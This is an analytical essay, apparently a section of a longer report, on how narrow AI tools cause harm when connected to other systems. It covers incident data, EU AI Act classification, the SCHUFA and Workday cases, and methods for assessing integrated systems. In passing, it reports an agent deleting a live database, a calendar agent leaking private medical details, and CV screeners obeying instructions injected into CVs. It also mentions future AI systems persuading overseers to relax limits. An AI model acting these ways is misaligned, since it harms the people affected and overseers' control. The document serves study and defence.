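*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, an audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, found that Boeing and the FAA followed the established certification process. Yet the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Following the existing process more strictly would therefore not have been enough. That process focused on what had changed and the areas it affected, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review team warned that a seemingly small change could affect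 the whole aircraft, including its crew.

### The CSET study of AI incidents

One famous accident can't show how often assessments miss a risk. Hoffmann's study, published in October 2025 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on many more from the AI Incident Database, which had collected more than 1,200 incidents and near misses by then.

CSET researchers had already annotated over 200 of these incidents. For each one, they traced the "chain of harm", the events that led from deployment to the harm, and required a direct link between the system's behaviour and the outcome. Hoffmann grouped the recurring patterns into six mechanisms. The three intentional ones are harm by design, misuse and attacks on AI systems. The other three are AI failures, failures of human oversight and integration harm, in which a working system does damage because it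 doesn't suit its setting.

The first set of incidents wasn't a random sample, and the database had grown by more than half since the work began in 2023. Hoffmann therefore classified a random sample of 200 incidents to check that the six mechanisms still fitted. She linked 89 of them (44.5%) to AI failure, by far the most common mechanism. Allowing for sampling error, the share in the whole database is probably between 38% and 51%.

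The other 111 incidents aren't all integration harms. The sample includes many cases of deliberate harm, and in 48 incidents Hoffmann couldn't tell whether someone had misused a system or built it to do damage. An incident can also have more than one mechanism.

The 89 cases also don't show how many harms better task testing would have prevented. Hoffmann's category of AI failure covers errors, malfunctions, declining performance and biased output, so it identifies what went wrong in the system but not why the consequences were serious. For example, the database has at least eleven incidents of wrongful arrest after a faulty facial recognition match. More accurate software could have prevented these arrests, but so could a rule that police need other evidence before arresting anyone. When McAfee deleted a Windows file, the harm likewise came from both a failure at the nominal task and an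 automatic response.

### Starbucks and Amazon

Hoffmann cites the software Starbucks used to schedule its staff as an example of integration harm. It predicted how busy each store would be and assigned shifts to match. Workers' schedules changed constantly, often at short notice, and their weekly hours varied widely, which made it hard for them to plan their lives or rely on their income.

More accurate predictions wouldn't necessarily have helped. Suppose a store with five workers needs 150 hours of work one week and 100 the next. If a system forecasts this perfectly and divides the hours equally, each worker gets 30 hours and then 20, and their pay falls by a third. A system that scheduled 125 hours every week would get both forecasts wrong but keep their pay steady. A test of forecasting accuracy would therefore rank the first system higher, even though the workers would prefer the second.

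In Hoffmann's other main example, an audit of Amazon found that searches for common vaccine-related terms listed products containing misinformation above accurate ones. Users who interacted with the misleading products then saw more of them on their homepages and in their recommendations. Hoffmann describes this as a side effect of the algorithms' normal function of promoting popular and relevant products.

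The evidence of harm is weaker for Amazon than for Starbucks. The audit results that Hoffmann describes cover what Amazon displayed but not whether anyone bought a misleading book, believed it or refused a vaccine because of it. The evidence is best for ShotSpotter, her third example, because researchers measured what happened to other emergency calls.

The Amazon case also depends on how one describes the nominal task. The search engine worked if its task was to show products that people click on, but failed if its task was to answer a question about vaccines. If Starbucks had defined its scheduling system's task as producing schedules that suit both the store and its staff, its own tests would have revealed the problem. When the task is described more narrowly, more of a system's harms count as integration harm instead of failure, so an owner can make the system look more reliable by narrowing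 the description.

Hoffmann acknowledges a similar difficulty with intent, because some companies may foresee a harm and go ahead anyway. Such cases fall somewhere between integration harm and harm by design. Since outsiders seldom know what a company foresaw, she treats the harm as unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise. This assumption probably moves some cases into the integration category.

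### Capability and the missing denominators

Hoffmann concludes that the risk of harm "correlates only weakly with model capabilities" so far. She bases this on examples in which single-purpose systems did serious harm, and doesn't calculate a correlation. To do that, she would need to measure each system's capability and the harm it did, including systems that never caused an incident.

Those examples refute the idea that only powerful models are dangerous, and they support her more cautious statement that a system's propensity to harm is "not always tied" to its capabilities. But they can't show how strong the relationship is, because incident counts lack a denominator, such as the number of systems in use or how many times people used them. The hypothetical figures below show how much the choice of denominator matters.

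| | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents in a year | 60 | 40 |
| Systems in use | 10,000 | 500 |
| Uses in a year | 10 billion | 500 billion |
| Incidents per 1,000 systems | 6 | 80 |
| Incidents per billion uses | 6 | 0.08 |

Narrow systems cause most of the incidents. However, the average general system is about 13 times as likely to be involved in an incident as the average narrow one, while a single use of a narrow system is 75 times as risky as a single use of a general one. A regulator deciding which systems to inspect might want the rate per system, and a customer might want the rate per use. An incident database supplies only the number of incidents, not either rate.

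Even that row depends on what journalists choose to cover. Hoffmann warns that the database over-represents incidents that attract attention or fit current debates, and may therefore under-represent integration harm. A celebrity deepfake is easy to report, but nobody waiting for the police in Chicago could have known that gunshot alerts were part of the reason for the wait.

Some harms never enter the database because they build up gradually, without a distinct event to report. Since one entry may cover a single event or a whole series, counting entries can give one offensive chatbot reply the same weight as years of biased risk scores. These gaps mean the database probably understates integration harm, but they don't show by how much.

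Hoffmann's claim also covers only the past. If the most capable models can cause rare but very large harm, a record of the first few years might contain no example of it. Past incidents therefore support paying attention to narrow systems more strongly than they support paying less attention to advanced ones.

### What task and model tests still catch

A competent test of the nominal task would have revealed many serious harms. Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people should receive under a Medicaid programme. According to Hoffmann, many people lost much of their care even though their needs hadn't changed. The algorithm mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and its calculations were wrong for more than 19% of participants.

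Neither the state agency nor the supplier found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. They could have caught the errors earlier by working through a sample of cases by hand and comparing the results with the algorithm's, without a sophisticated study of the setting in which the software was used.

Task tests are also practical, because a developer can run them before knowing who will use the system. A company that sells a fraud classifier to 500 banks can't foresee that one bank's lending team will find the scores in a log. But whoever makes the connection has less excuse than the developer. The engineer who links fraud flags to an account freeze knows what the new program does, and Boeing both designed MCAS and raised its limit. The hardest case is an undeclared consumer, because neither team has enough information to assess the connection.

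For a general model, capability tests can cover even integrations that nobody foresaw, because the model's absolute capabilities limit what it can do in any deployment. If it can't write working attack code under any conditions, connecting it to a command line won't change that. But testers have to try it with suitable tools and information, since these can add to its abilities.

The ceiling is less useful when the model does have the ability, because it doesn't show how much harm a particular deployment will do. It is no use for the fraud classifier, whose only ability is harmless in itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) likewise argues that limited systems can be hard to control when connected to consequential decisions, but it is conceptual and doesn't analyse incidents.

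### Is safety a property of the model?

In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that whether an output is harmful usually depends on context the model lacks. For example, an email asking someone to click a link and check an invoice is routine if the link leads to a real invoice and fraudulent if it leads to a fake login page. A model that writes the email may have no information about where the link goes or what the sender intends.

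Testing or training a model can't fully prevent its misuse for phishing, because the information that separates a phishing email from an ordinary one isn't in the text. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for example in email filters. They still consider adversarial testing useful as an early warning of what attackers may soon be able to do. Hoffmann agrees that safeguards against writing phishing emails will probably also stop a model from writing some ordinary ones.

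Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel give a serious reply in *Protecting Society From AI Misuse* (2025), from which Hoffmann takes the idea of this trade-off. They accept that restricting a model's capabilities can reduce legitimate use more than misuse, but argue that restrictions are still justified when the potential harm is high, other defences are insufficient and the restriction can be narrowly targeted. One of their examples is predicting new toxins. A company's email filter can still stop a phishing message after it has been written, but there may be no comparable defence once someone has a recipe for a poison.

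If 1,000 companies build on one model, its developer can add a single safeguard that helps all of them. Relying on each company to add its own would leave those that never assess their systems exposed.

Anderljung and colleagues can accept that safety depends on context. A car's stopping distance depends on the road, the load and the driver, yet a standard brake test still helps a buyer choose between cars. Models can differ in a similar way. In Li and colleagues' simulated workplaces, where the tools and targets were the same, some models often broke the rules and one never did.

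Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no test of a model alone can certify every system built on it. Their argument is strongest for everyday outputs such as emails and weakest for a few dangerous abilities that have little legitimate use and few later safeguards. The disagreement largely disappears for narrow models. A fraud classifier's score, for example, does harm only through what it triggers, so no filter on the classifier's output could separate harmful scores from harmless ones.

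## How the law classifies a narrow task inside a larger system

A law that puts extra duties on some AI systems needs a test for which systems qualify. The test can be the purpose the supplier states, how heavily people rely on the system's output, or which human job the system has taken over. These tests usually give the same result for a tool that works alone, but they can give different results once someone connects it to another program.

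The EU's AI Act classifies a tool mainly by its supplier's stated purpose. A European court ruling on credit scores and a lawsuit in California depend more on what a tool does in practice.

### Intended purpose in the AI Act

The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Some of these are products that need an outside safety check under the EU laws listed in Annex I, or safety components of such products. The rest have a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, policing and essential services. The provider, usually the company that develops and sells the system, has to manage its risks, document it and design it so that people can oversee it.

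Whether Annex III applies depends on the system's intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines this as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use, as the provider describes them in its instructions, advertising, statements and technical documentation. This is wider than the system's nominal task. If the nominal task is to score payments for fraud, the intended purpose might also include a bank's use of those scores to freeze accounts.

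In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the European Commission tells providers to describe a system consistently across all their materials. A company can't escape the rules by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its sales pitch promotes them. If a company presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's purpose.

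The list in Annex III is exhaustive. It includes evaluating a person's creditworthiness but explicitly excludes detecting financial fraud. The European Commission adds that a fraud detection system stays outside this category even if someone may use its output to assess creditworthiness. The example bank's classifier would therefore not be high-risk even when the lending team uses its scores. The lending team's own program would probably be high-risk if it is complex enough to count as an AI system, because its purpose is to judge borrowers.

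Annex III doesn't list freezing accounts over suspected fraud either, so the bank could lock out 4,995 honest customers a day without its classifier becoming high-risk under that annex. The list also doesn't cover sorting software issues, so Cline's bot would probably have fallen outside it even though it could run commands.

### The exemption for narrow tasks

Even a system with a listed use can escape the high-risk category. Under Article 6(3), its provider may exempt it if at least one of these conditions holds:

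- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as removing duplicate documents.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by making a text clearer.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing files.

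The law exempts such a system because it typically doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. The Commission reads the conditions for exemption narrowly. A school could use an exempt system to sort applications by the grade each child is applying for, but not by how suitable the children are. Scoring and ranking generally don't qualify as narrow procedural tasks, and making a recommendation about a particular case doesn't count as preparatory work.

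A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate things such as a person's reliability, health or performance at work. This excludes many models that are narrow in the technical sense. For example, a model that does nothing except score each job applicant's suitability is still profiling them.

Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify. Meeting one condition is enough, and they don't have to assess separately whether the system poses a significant risk. They must record their reasons and register the system in an EU database. Regulators can later overrule them, and can impose penalties if they misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

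An exemption can depend on how a tool's output is used, as one of the Commission's examples shows. A tool checks applicants' professional qualifications against official registers and returns "confirmed" or "not confirmed". The Commission considers this a narrow procedural task when staff follow up any problems by hand. If "not confirmed" instead triggered a rejection, the same output would decide who was excluded, and an applicant who had changed her name after qualifying could lose the job because her name didn't match the register.

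### Components of a larger system

Paragraph 75 of the draft guidelines, which the Commission published on 19 May 2026, covers several AI systems that form part of a more complex one. If their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about someone, the Commission would classify the whole configuration as a single system. A company couldn't avoid the high-risk rules by dividing a hiring system into a parser, a scorer and a sorter and claiming an exemption for each. The same applies to agentic systems whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

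Paragraph 76 lets a procedural or preparatory function keep its exemption if it is "genuinely separable" from the high-risk system and its outputs don't materially influence the case. A program that schedules interviews around people's calendars would probably qualify, even if it worked alongside a program that chose whom to interview. The law firm Freshfields calls this a limited carve-out. Another firm, Pinsent Masons, quotes a lawyer who welcomes the joint assessment of components as a helpful signal for agentic systems.

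The draft isn't entirely consistent. Under paragraph 75, an agentic system's components lose their exemptions only if the system's linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. But paragraph 90 denies the exemption to a component that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without repeating that requirement. On a literal reading of paragraph 90, a date formatter could become high-risk because an agent uses it. The Commission probably didn't intend this, since paragraph 90 refers back to the earlier discussion, though with the wrong paragraph number.

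BSA, a software industry group, objects to the whole approach in *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026). It argues that the developer of a low-risk component could acquire high-risk duties because of another company's later use, which the developer may not know about and can't control. BSA also considers the term "material influence" too vague because it could extend to an entire business process.

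BSA has a good point about the wording on components, because paragraph 90 would make the component itself high-risk, not just the combined system, and the draft doesn't say clearly who would then be responsible for the component. BSA is less convincing when it says that providers of general-purpose systems would have to prevent every foreseeable high-risk use. The Commission's test concerns how a provider presents and limits its product in writing, and meeting that test is much easier than making misuse technically impossible.

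The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The guidelines were still a draft when BSA criticised them in September 2026. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the consultation closed on 23 July and that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

### Article 25 and repurposed systems

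Under Article 25, a company that didn't build a system can take on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The last case matters most for narrow tools, because the company can change the purpose without modifying the model.

The original supplier then stops being the provider of that system. It must still cooperate with the new provider and hand over the necessary information, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. That exception is fair to a careful supplier, but it could leave the new provider responsible for a model whose training data and test results it has never seen. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

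### A CV-sorting tool connected to automatic rejection

Suppose a company sells a tool that reads CVs and files each one by the applicant's degree in a database that recruiters can search. The Commission gives almost the same example and considers it exempt. (The draft calls it a narrow procedural task but cites the letter of Article 6(3) for preparatory tasks.)

An employer uses the tool for an engineering job that attracts 2,000 applicants, 600 of whom have the required degree. The tool files 18 of those 600 CVs (3%) under the wrong heading, but a recruiter who searches the database for relevant experience may still find them.

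The employer then adds a rule that rejects everyone the tool hasn't filed under "engineering". The tool is as accurate as before, but the system now rejects 18 qualified people without a recruiter reading their CVs. Filtering job applications is a listed use in Annex III, so the combined system is high-risk.

| Configuration | Likely status | Who has the provider's duties |
|---|---|---|
| The tool files CVs by degree for recruiters to search | Exempt | The supplier only documents and registers the exemption |
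| The supplier adds a score for each applicant's suitability | High-risk, because profiling rules out the exemption | The supplier |
| The employer connects the original tool to automatic rejection | High-risk | The employer, under Article 25 |
| A recruiter has to confirm each of those rejections | High-risk | The employer, under Article 25 |
| The supplier sells the tool and the rejection rule as a package | High-risk | The supplier |

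Adding a recruiter to review the output doesn't change a system's classification. The European Commission says that human involvement doesn't affect a system's intended purpose. It can help show that a task is preparatory, but a provider can't obtain the exemption simply by requiring a person to approve the output. High-risk systems must have human oversight, so it would be strange if promising oversight removed that duty. The classification therefore doesn't depend on a reviewer catching the tool's errors.

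The employer's rule may be a single line of ordinary code, which isn't an AI system under the Act. Paragraph 75 might then not apply, because it concerns combinations of several AI systems. Article 25 doesn't require the added code to be an AI system. However simple that code is, the employer has changed the purpose of the supplier's AI system by using it to filter applicants when it was meant for filing.

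The case is harder when a supplier's manual explains how to send the tool's categories to a program that rejects job applicants. The supplier could say that the employer chose the rule, but the manual would suggest that filtering was always part of the tool's intended purpose. The supplier's claim to an exemption would then look weak even before any customer had connected the tool to such a program.

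None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the Annex III duties would have started.

The delay happened partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025), an overview by the European Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026. The bodies published the first harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, in October 2026.

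Older systems may remain exempt for longer. The European Commission describes a transitional rule under which systems already on the market at a cut-off date are covered only if their design later changes significantly. That wording applies more clearly to replacing a system's model than to connecting the system to something new. If an employer bought a CV tool before the cut-off and later adds a rejection rule, whether the law covers the tool could depend on whether the addition changes the tool's design or only its use.

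### SCHUFA and the score as a decision

EU data protection law already applies to such systems but uses a different test. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include cases where the person explicitly consents or the decision is necessary for a contract.

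This seems to exempt a scoring company, because it produces a number and someone else makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made that argument in case C-634/21, which the EU's Court of Justice decided on 7 December 2023.

A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of the method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It said it only supplied information to its customers, who made the decisions. A German court asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22.

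The Court held that it could, if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court had found that a low enough score led lenders to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case.

The Court was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could say it had made no decision and so owed no explanation under the rules on automated decisions. The lender would owe one but might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Treating the score as the decision puts the duty on the company that can explain it.

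Under the SCHUFA ruling, whether a credit score counts as an automated decision depends partly on how the recipient uses it. The same score could be an automated decision when one bank treats it as final, but only a piece of information when another gives it little weight. The AI Act can also cover scores used by others, since the Commission includes credit scores that an agency shares with lenders or landlords. But the test under the Act is whether the agency intended the score for such uses, while in SCHUFA it was how strongly the recipients relied on it.

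The reasoning could extend to the shared fraud list. If other banks refuse an account to almost everyone on the list, the first bank's flag effectively determines their decision. The first bank would struggle to defend itself by saying that it had used the flag only for a $5 hold. However, SCHUFA concerned a probability of repayment, and a court would have to decide whether to treat a yes/no flag the same way. The CV tool's label fits even less well, since "engineering degree" is a fact about an applicant rather than a prediction. An employer that automatically rejects people because of the label is itself making an automated decision, so Article 22 could cover the rejection even without SCHUFA.

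The Court didn't say how strong the reliance has to be, and a refusal rate alone can't show how much lenders rely on a score. Suppose lenders refuse 90% of people with low scores. The score changed few outcomes if they would have refused 85% of the same people anyway because of their income, but it changed most outcomes if they would have refused only 20%. An agency rarely has the data to tell these cases apart, so it may not know whether its scores count as decisions.

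### Mobley v. Workday

US federal law has no equivalent of Annex III. Anti-discrimination law starts from who made an employment decision and whom it harmed. A case in California is testing whether that law can apply to a software supplier.

Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. His claims depended on whether the law covers a company that supplies hiring tools to employers.

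In July 2024, the court allowed the main part of the case to go ahead. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) explains that a third party can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer delegated a traditional function to it, such as rejecting candidates. The court dismissed the intentional discrimination claims but kept the disparate impact claims, which concern practices that disproportionately harm one group, whether or not anyone intended the harm.

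The court distinguished software that applies an employer's criteria "in a rote way" from software that participates in the decision. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules that Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* quotes the court's view that Workday's tools, as alleged, fell into the second category because they recommended some candidates and rejected others. At that stage, the court had to assume that the allegations were true.

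On this approach, the supplier of the CV-filing tool would be in a fairly strong position, because the employer chose the degree requirement and wrote the rejection rule, and the tool only read the CVs. If the tool instead learned from past hires which applicants to reject, the supplier would have taken over more of the recruiter's job. The employer could be liable for discrimination in either case.

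In May 2025, the court provisionally let people pursue the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have joined. On 22 June 2026, it also let claims under California employment law proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, report that those claims were sufficiently connected to the state because the tools were allegedly designed and operated from there.

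Workday is trying to stop applicants from suing as a group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), on 10 November the company opposed the plaintiffs' motion for class certification and filed its own motion to break up the age group. The court will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says employers decide whether to switch on each feature and how to configure it, so a court would have to examine Workday's role job by job.

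Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored most of the people who joined the age claim. Applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This is weak evidence that the features make no difference. Most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing, so a tool could greatly lower older applicants' chances without changing the typical outcome. Comparing success rates by age would be more useful, but Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include age.

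No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminated. But the dispute already shows that judging a tool by its effects is hard in practice, because somebody has to reconstruct how hundreds of employers used it.

### New York City's test of human discretion

Whether New York City's Local Law 144 applies to a tool depends on how far the tool replaces human judgement. The law, enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring or promotion. An employer that uses one must have had it independently audited for bias within the past year, publish a summary of the audit, and notify candidates.

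Under the city's rules, the quoted phrase applies when an employer relies only on the tool's score, label or ranking, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person. Automatically rejecting anyone not filed under "engineering" would count, because nothing else affects the outcome.

This test is more concrete than "draws strongly" but easier to avoid. Suppose an employer averages three marks out of 10, from an AI tool, an interview and a reference. The tool's mark has no more weight than either of the others, so the law seems not to apply. But if the tool's marks range from 2 to 10, while the interview marks all lie between 7 and 8 and the reference marks between 8 and 9, the tool can move an applicant's average by up to 2.7 points and the other two criteria together by less than 0.7. The tool's marks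 would then largely determine the ranking.

An employer can also change how the law applies to it by adjusting the weights, without telling the supplier. The rule reflects a tool's actual use more closely than the AI Act's focus on intended purpose does, but it is based on the output's formal role in a decision, which can differ from its influence.

### Arguments for and against classifying by stated purpose

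The main advantage of classifying a tool by its stated purpose is that the supplier can do it before selling anything. If 500 employers buy the CV tool, a test based on reliance could produce 500 separate classifications, and any of them could change when an employer edited a rule. The supplier can't prepare documents or design safeguards for a classification that depends on settings its customers may later change.

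Classifying a tool by its stated purpose also keeps high-risk duties from applying to harmless uses. If only five of the 500 employers connect the tool to automatic rejection, treating it as high-risk from the start would burden the supplier because of 1% of its customers. Article 25 instead puts the duties on those five employers. BSA argues that regulators and users benefit from having one identifiable company accountable for each high-risk system.

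However, the provider writes the description that determines its own duties. The Commission's rule that advertising and manuals count as part of that description should catch a company that says one thing to regulators and another to customers. The rule does less when a supplier honestly describes a narrow task but its customers use the output for something else.

Article 25 can deal with those customers only if somebody notices that the purpose has changed. The employer that adds one line of code may not know that it has become a provider under EU law. The example bank's lending team may see the borrowed fraud score as just another column in a database. In such cases nobody carries out the duty, even though the law has assigned it correctly.

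A stated purpose is least informative when a general model does a narrow job. A supplier can limit the stated purpose to labelling issues, but this doesn't reduce what the model can do if a customer gives it a command line. BSA complains that the Commission's approach to general-purpose systems turns a purpose test into a capability test. Some attention to capability seems justified for these systems, because the stated purpose is a poor guide to what could go wrong. The draft gives capability only limited weight, since classification still depends on whether the possible uses are listed in Annex III.

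Judging a system by reliance or effect avoids these problems, but the judgment often comes only after people have been harmed. The SCHUFA case reached the Court of Justice after someone was refused a loan, and Mobley's case has lasted almost four years without a ruling on discrimination. The law can combine the two approaches by basing a supplier's duties before sale on the product's stated purpose, and the duties of whoever connects it to a decision on its actual use.

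Article 25 already comes close to this, but it applies only when the new use is high-risk. The engineer who changes the bank's response to fraud flags from a hold to a freeze doesn't trigger it, because Annex III lists neither use.

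## Methods for assessing the integrated system

Where the law doesn't require a new assessment, the bank needs its own rule for when to reassess the system and its own method for doing so. Researchers have proposed several methods, most of them designed for AI agents or the most advanced models. Some need to be adjusted before they can be used on a fraud score.

### Auditing changes in access

Sharkey and colleagues want an audit of any decision that expands a system's affordances. Their examples include giving a system more users, building it into more software, connecting a tool, feeding its output to another model, training it on live interactions and loosening a guardrail. They also want a new audit when someone changes a database the model retrieves text from.

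The auditors examine the proposed change through a risk assessment, scenario planning and tests, then decide whether it can go ahead, perhaps with a small group of trusted users first. Sharkey and colleagues want both internal and external auditors to have the power to make this decision. They see little purpose in testing unless a bad result has an enforceable consequence, such as stopping the deployment. Deployment audits cover the access a company means to give, while security audits cover access it gives by accident. In the PocketOS case, a deployment audit might have approved the agent's work in the test environment, while a security audit might have found the token in an unrelated file.

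The proposal is clearer about when to audit than about how to do it. It also depends on someone noticing that access has grown. This could be missed in a case like that of the lending team, which found fraud scores in a log and never asked anyone for a new affordance.

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix and colleagues offer more specific questions. An assessor first considers the job and the setting, including failures that could cascade through connected systems, whether or not these use AI. For each affordance, the assessor asks whether the task needs it, what actions it could enable and what harm those actions could do. The assessor then cuts permissions to the minimum and weighs the benefit of each one against the loss of human oversight. A deployer can do this without knowing much about the model. Stix and colleagues designed the method this way because they think researchers don't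 yet agree on which abilities would lead to a loss of control.

Asking whether a bot that labels issues needs a command line might settle the matter in a minute. If it does, the next question is much harder, because nobody can list every action a command line allows. Stix and colleagues also admit that tight limits make a system less useful, so companies will be tempted to relax them. They add that future systems might persuade people to relax the limits or find a way around them. Their main concern is harm on a national scale or worse. They class an agent's deletion of a company database as only a "deviation", but the same questions would have been useful in that case.

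### Assessing capabilities instead of tools

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, by researchers at Singapore's government technology agency and the Singapore University of Technology and Design, presents the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, which groups tools by what they let an agent do. It lists 13 capabilities, such as running code, making business transactions and sending official communications. Several search tools may give an agent the same ability, so a separate rule for each would be repetitive. A single GitHub server can let an agent both read proposed changes and commit code, so one rule for the whole server would be too crude.

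Developers declare their agent's capabilities, components and design. A central governance team keeps a register that links each of these to known risks and controls. The team scores every applicable risk from 1 to 5 for impact and likelihood, and requires controls for those that reach both of the company's thresholds. It then considers what risk remains. In a hypothetical example, a web research agent has 38 applicable risks, of which 10 reach the thresholds of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. These 10 have 17 associated controls. A coding agent has 48 applicable risks, of which 25 require controls under a stricter policy.

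A single score can remove a serious risk from the list. The coding example rates database deletion at 3 for impact because the agent deploys apps only to a staging environment. A company with an impact threshold of 4 would therefore drop this risk, on the assumption that staging and live systems are separate. That separation failed at PocketOS, where an agent working in staging deleted the live database.

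The framework recommends keeping only risks that research or real cases support, which makes the register manageable but leaves out new risks. It mentions risks from combinations of capabilities but gives no procedure for finding them. It also covers only agents, so it misses systems such as a fraud classifier, which has none of the 13 capabilities even though the program that freezes accounts based on its output can change customer records.

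### Working backwards from losses

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, begins with the losses that people want to avoid. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes how analysts model a system as a hierarchy of controllers, which act on processes and receive feedback from them. The analysts look for control actions that would be unsafe and write scenarios for how each could happen. STPA distinguishes four ways in which an action can be unsafe, which for an account freeze would be:

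- The bank doesn't freeze an account that a thief is using.
- The bank freezes an honest customer's account.
- The freeze comes too late, after the money has gone.
- The freeze lasts too long, after the customer has proved who they are.

An accuracy test measures how often the classifier contributes to the first two. The others depend on the speed of the freezing program and the support team.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to a calendar agent whose one narrow job is to resolve scheduling conflicts. The agent has three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email. In the paper's example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the treatment in its email to colleagues, even though there is no attacker and every tool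 works as intended.

The analysts first identify the people involved, here the user and the other attendees, and list what each group values, such as privacy or prompt notice. They turn each value into a possible loss, work out which behavior could cause the important losses, and then write rules that software can check. For example, an email must contain nothing private to anyone but its recipient, and each attendee must get one email after every change to an event. A program outside the agent would enforce the rules by blocking, requiring or allowing a tool call, or by asking the user.

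Doshi and colleagues checked this design in a formal model, using software that tries every sequence of steps up to a set length. The software quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people under the rules. The result depends on private data being labeled correctly, which MCP doesn't require, and the program to enforce the rules was still only planned. One of their stricter options, blocking email once the agent has listed events, looks unworkable because the agent presumably has to list events to find a conflict before emailing the attendees.

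*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to a published safety case for advanced AI and found that it can identify causes of hazards that less structured analysis may miss. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to a tool in which a language model helps with hazard analysis. The hazards included an unlogged model call and a report emailed with unresolved validation errors, neither of which would be found by testing the model's answers. But STPA covers only what the analysts include in their diagram, so it can also miss undeclared consumers, which are other systems that use the model's output without the analysts' knowledge.

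### Assessments by deployers

In an impact assessment, the organisation deploying a system describes the decision the system will affect, who is subject to that decision, how it could harm them and how they can challenge it. The deployer knows the system's connections better than the supplier does, but it also has a reason to approve its own project.

Outside auditors can find problems that the deploying institution has missed. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) draws on audits and assessments mainly concerning the Global South, and reports material problems in every system examined that the deploying institution hadn't identified, including misleading headline metrics and scores applied outside their intended scope. Often nobody had run the relevant analysis. The paper describes its authors' own work on systems that may not be typical, so finding problems in all of them doesn't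 mean that every deployed system has such problems.

A deployer can also test its own configuration. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) audited CV screening using four language models, 210 CVs and 14 job roles. It tested separately whether the system judged qualifications sensibly and whether it let only authorised people change the rules. At worst, the system complied with about 65% of override requests from insiders without permission and about 96% of instructions hidden in CVs. Stating the permissions explicitly and separating CV text from instructions could reduce these figures to 1% and below 6% respectively, though the benefit varied between models.

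Roy and colleagues also checked that the system obeyed administrators who were entitled to make exceptions, since a system that refused every request would look secure but block legitimate ones. Testing how well the models read CVs would not have shown any of this. The experiment ends with the system's assessment, so an employer would still have to find out what its own software does to the people the system rejects.

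### Monitoring published tools

A regulator can't examine every company's agents, but it can monitor which tools developers publish. Stein tried this with UK financial authorities, including the Bank of England. A language model graded each server in the tool data described earlier on a five-point scale: no payment function, reading payment records, creating payment requests, paying through a service such as PayPal, and sending money directly. Human validators agreed with 83% of its classifications.

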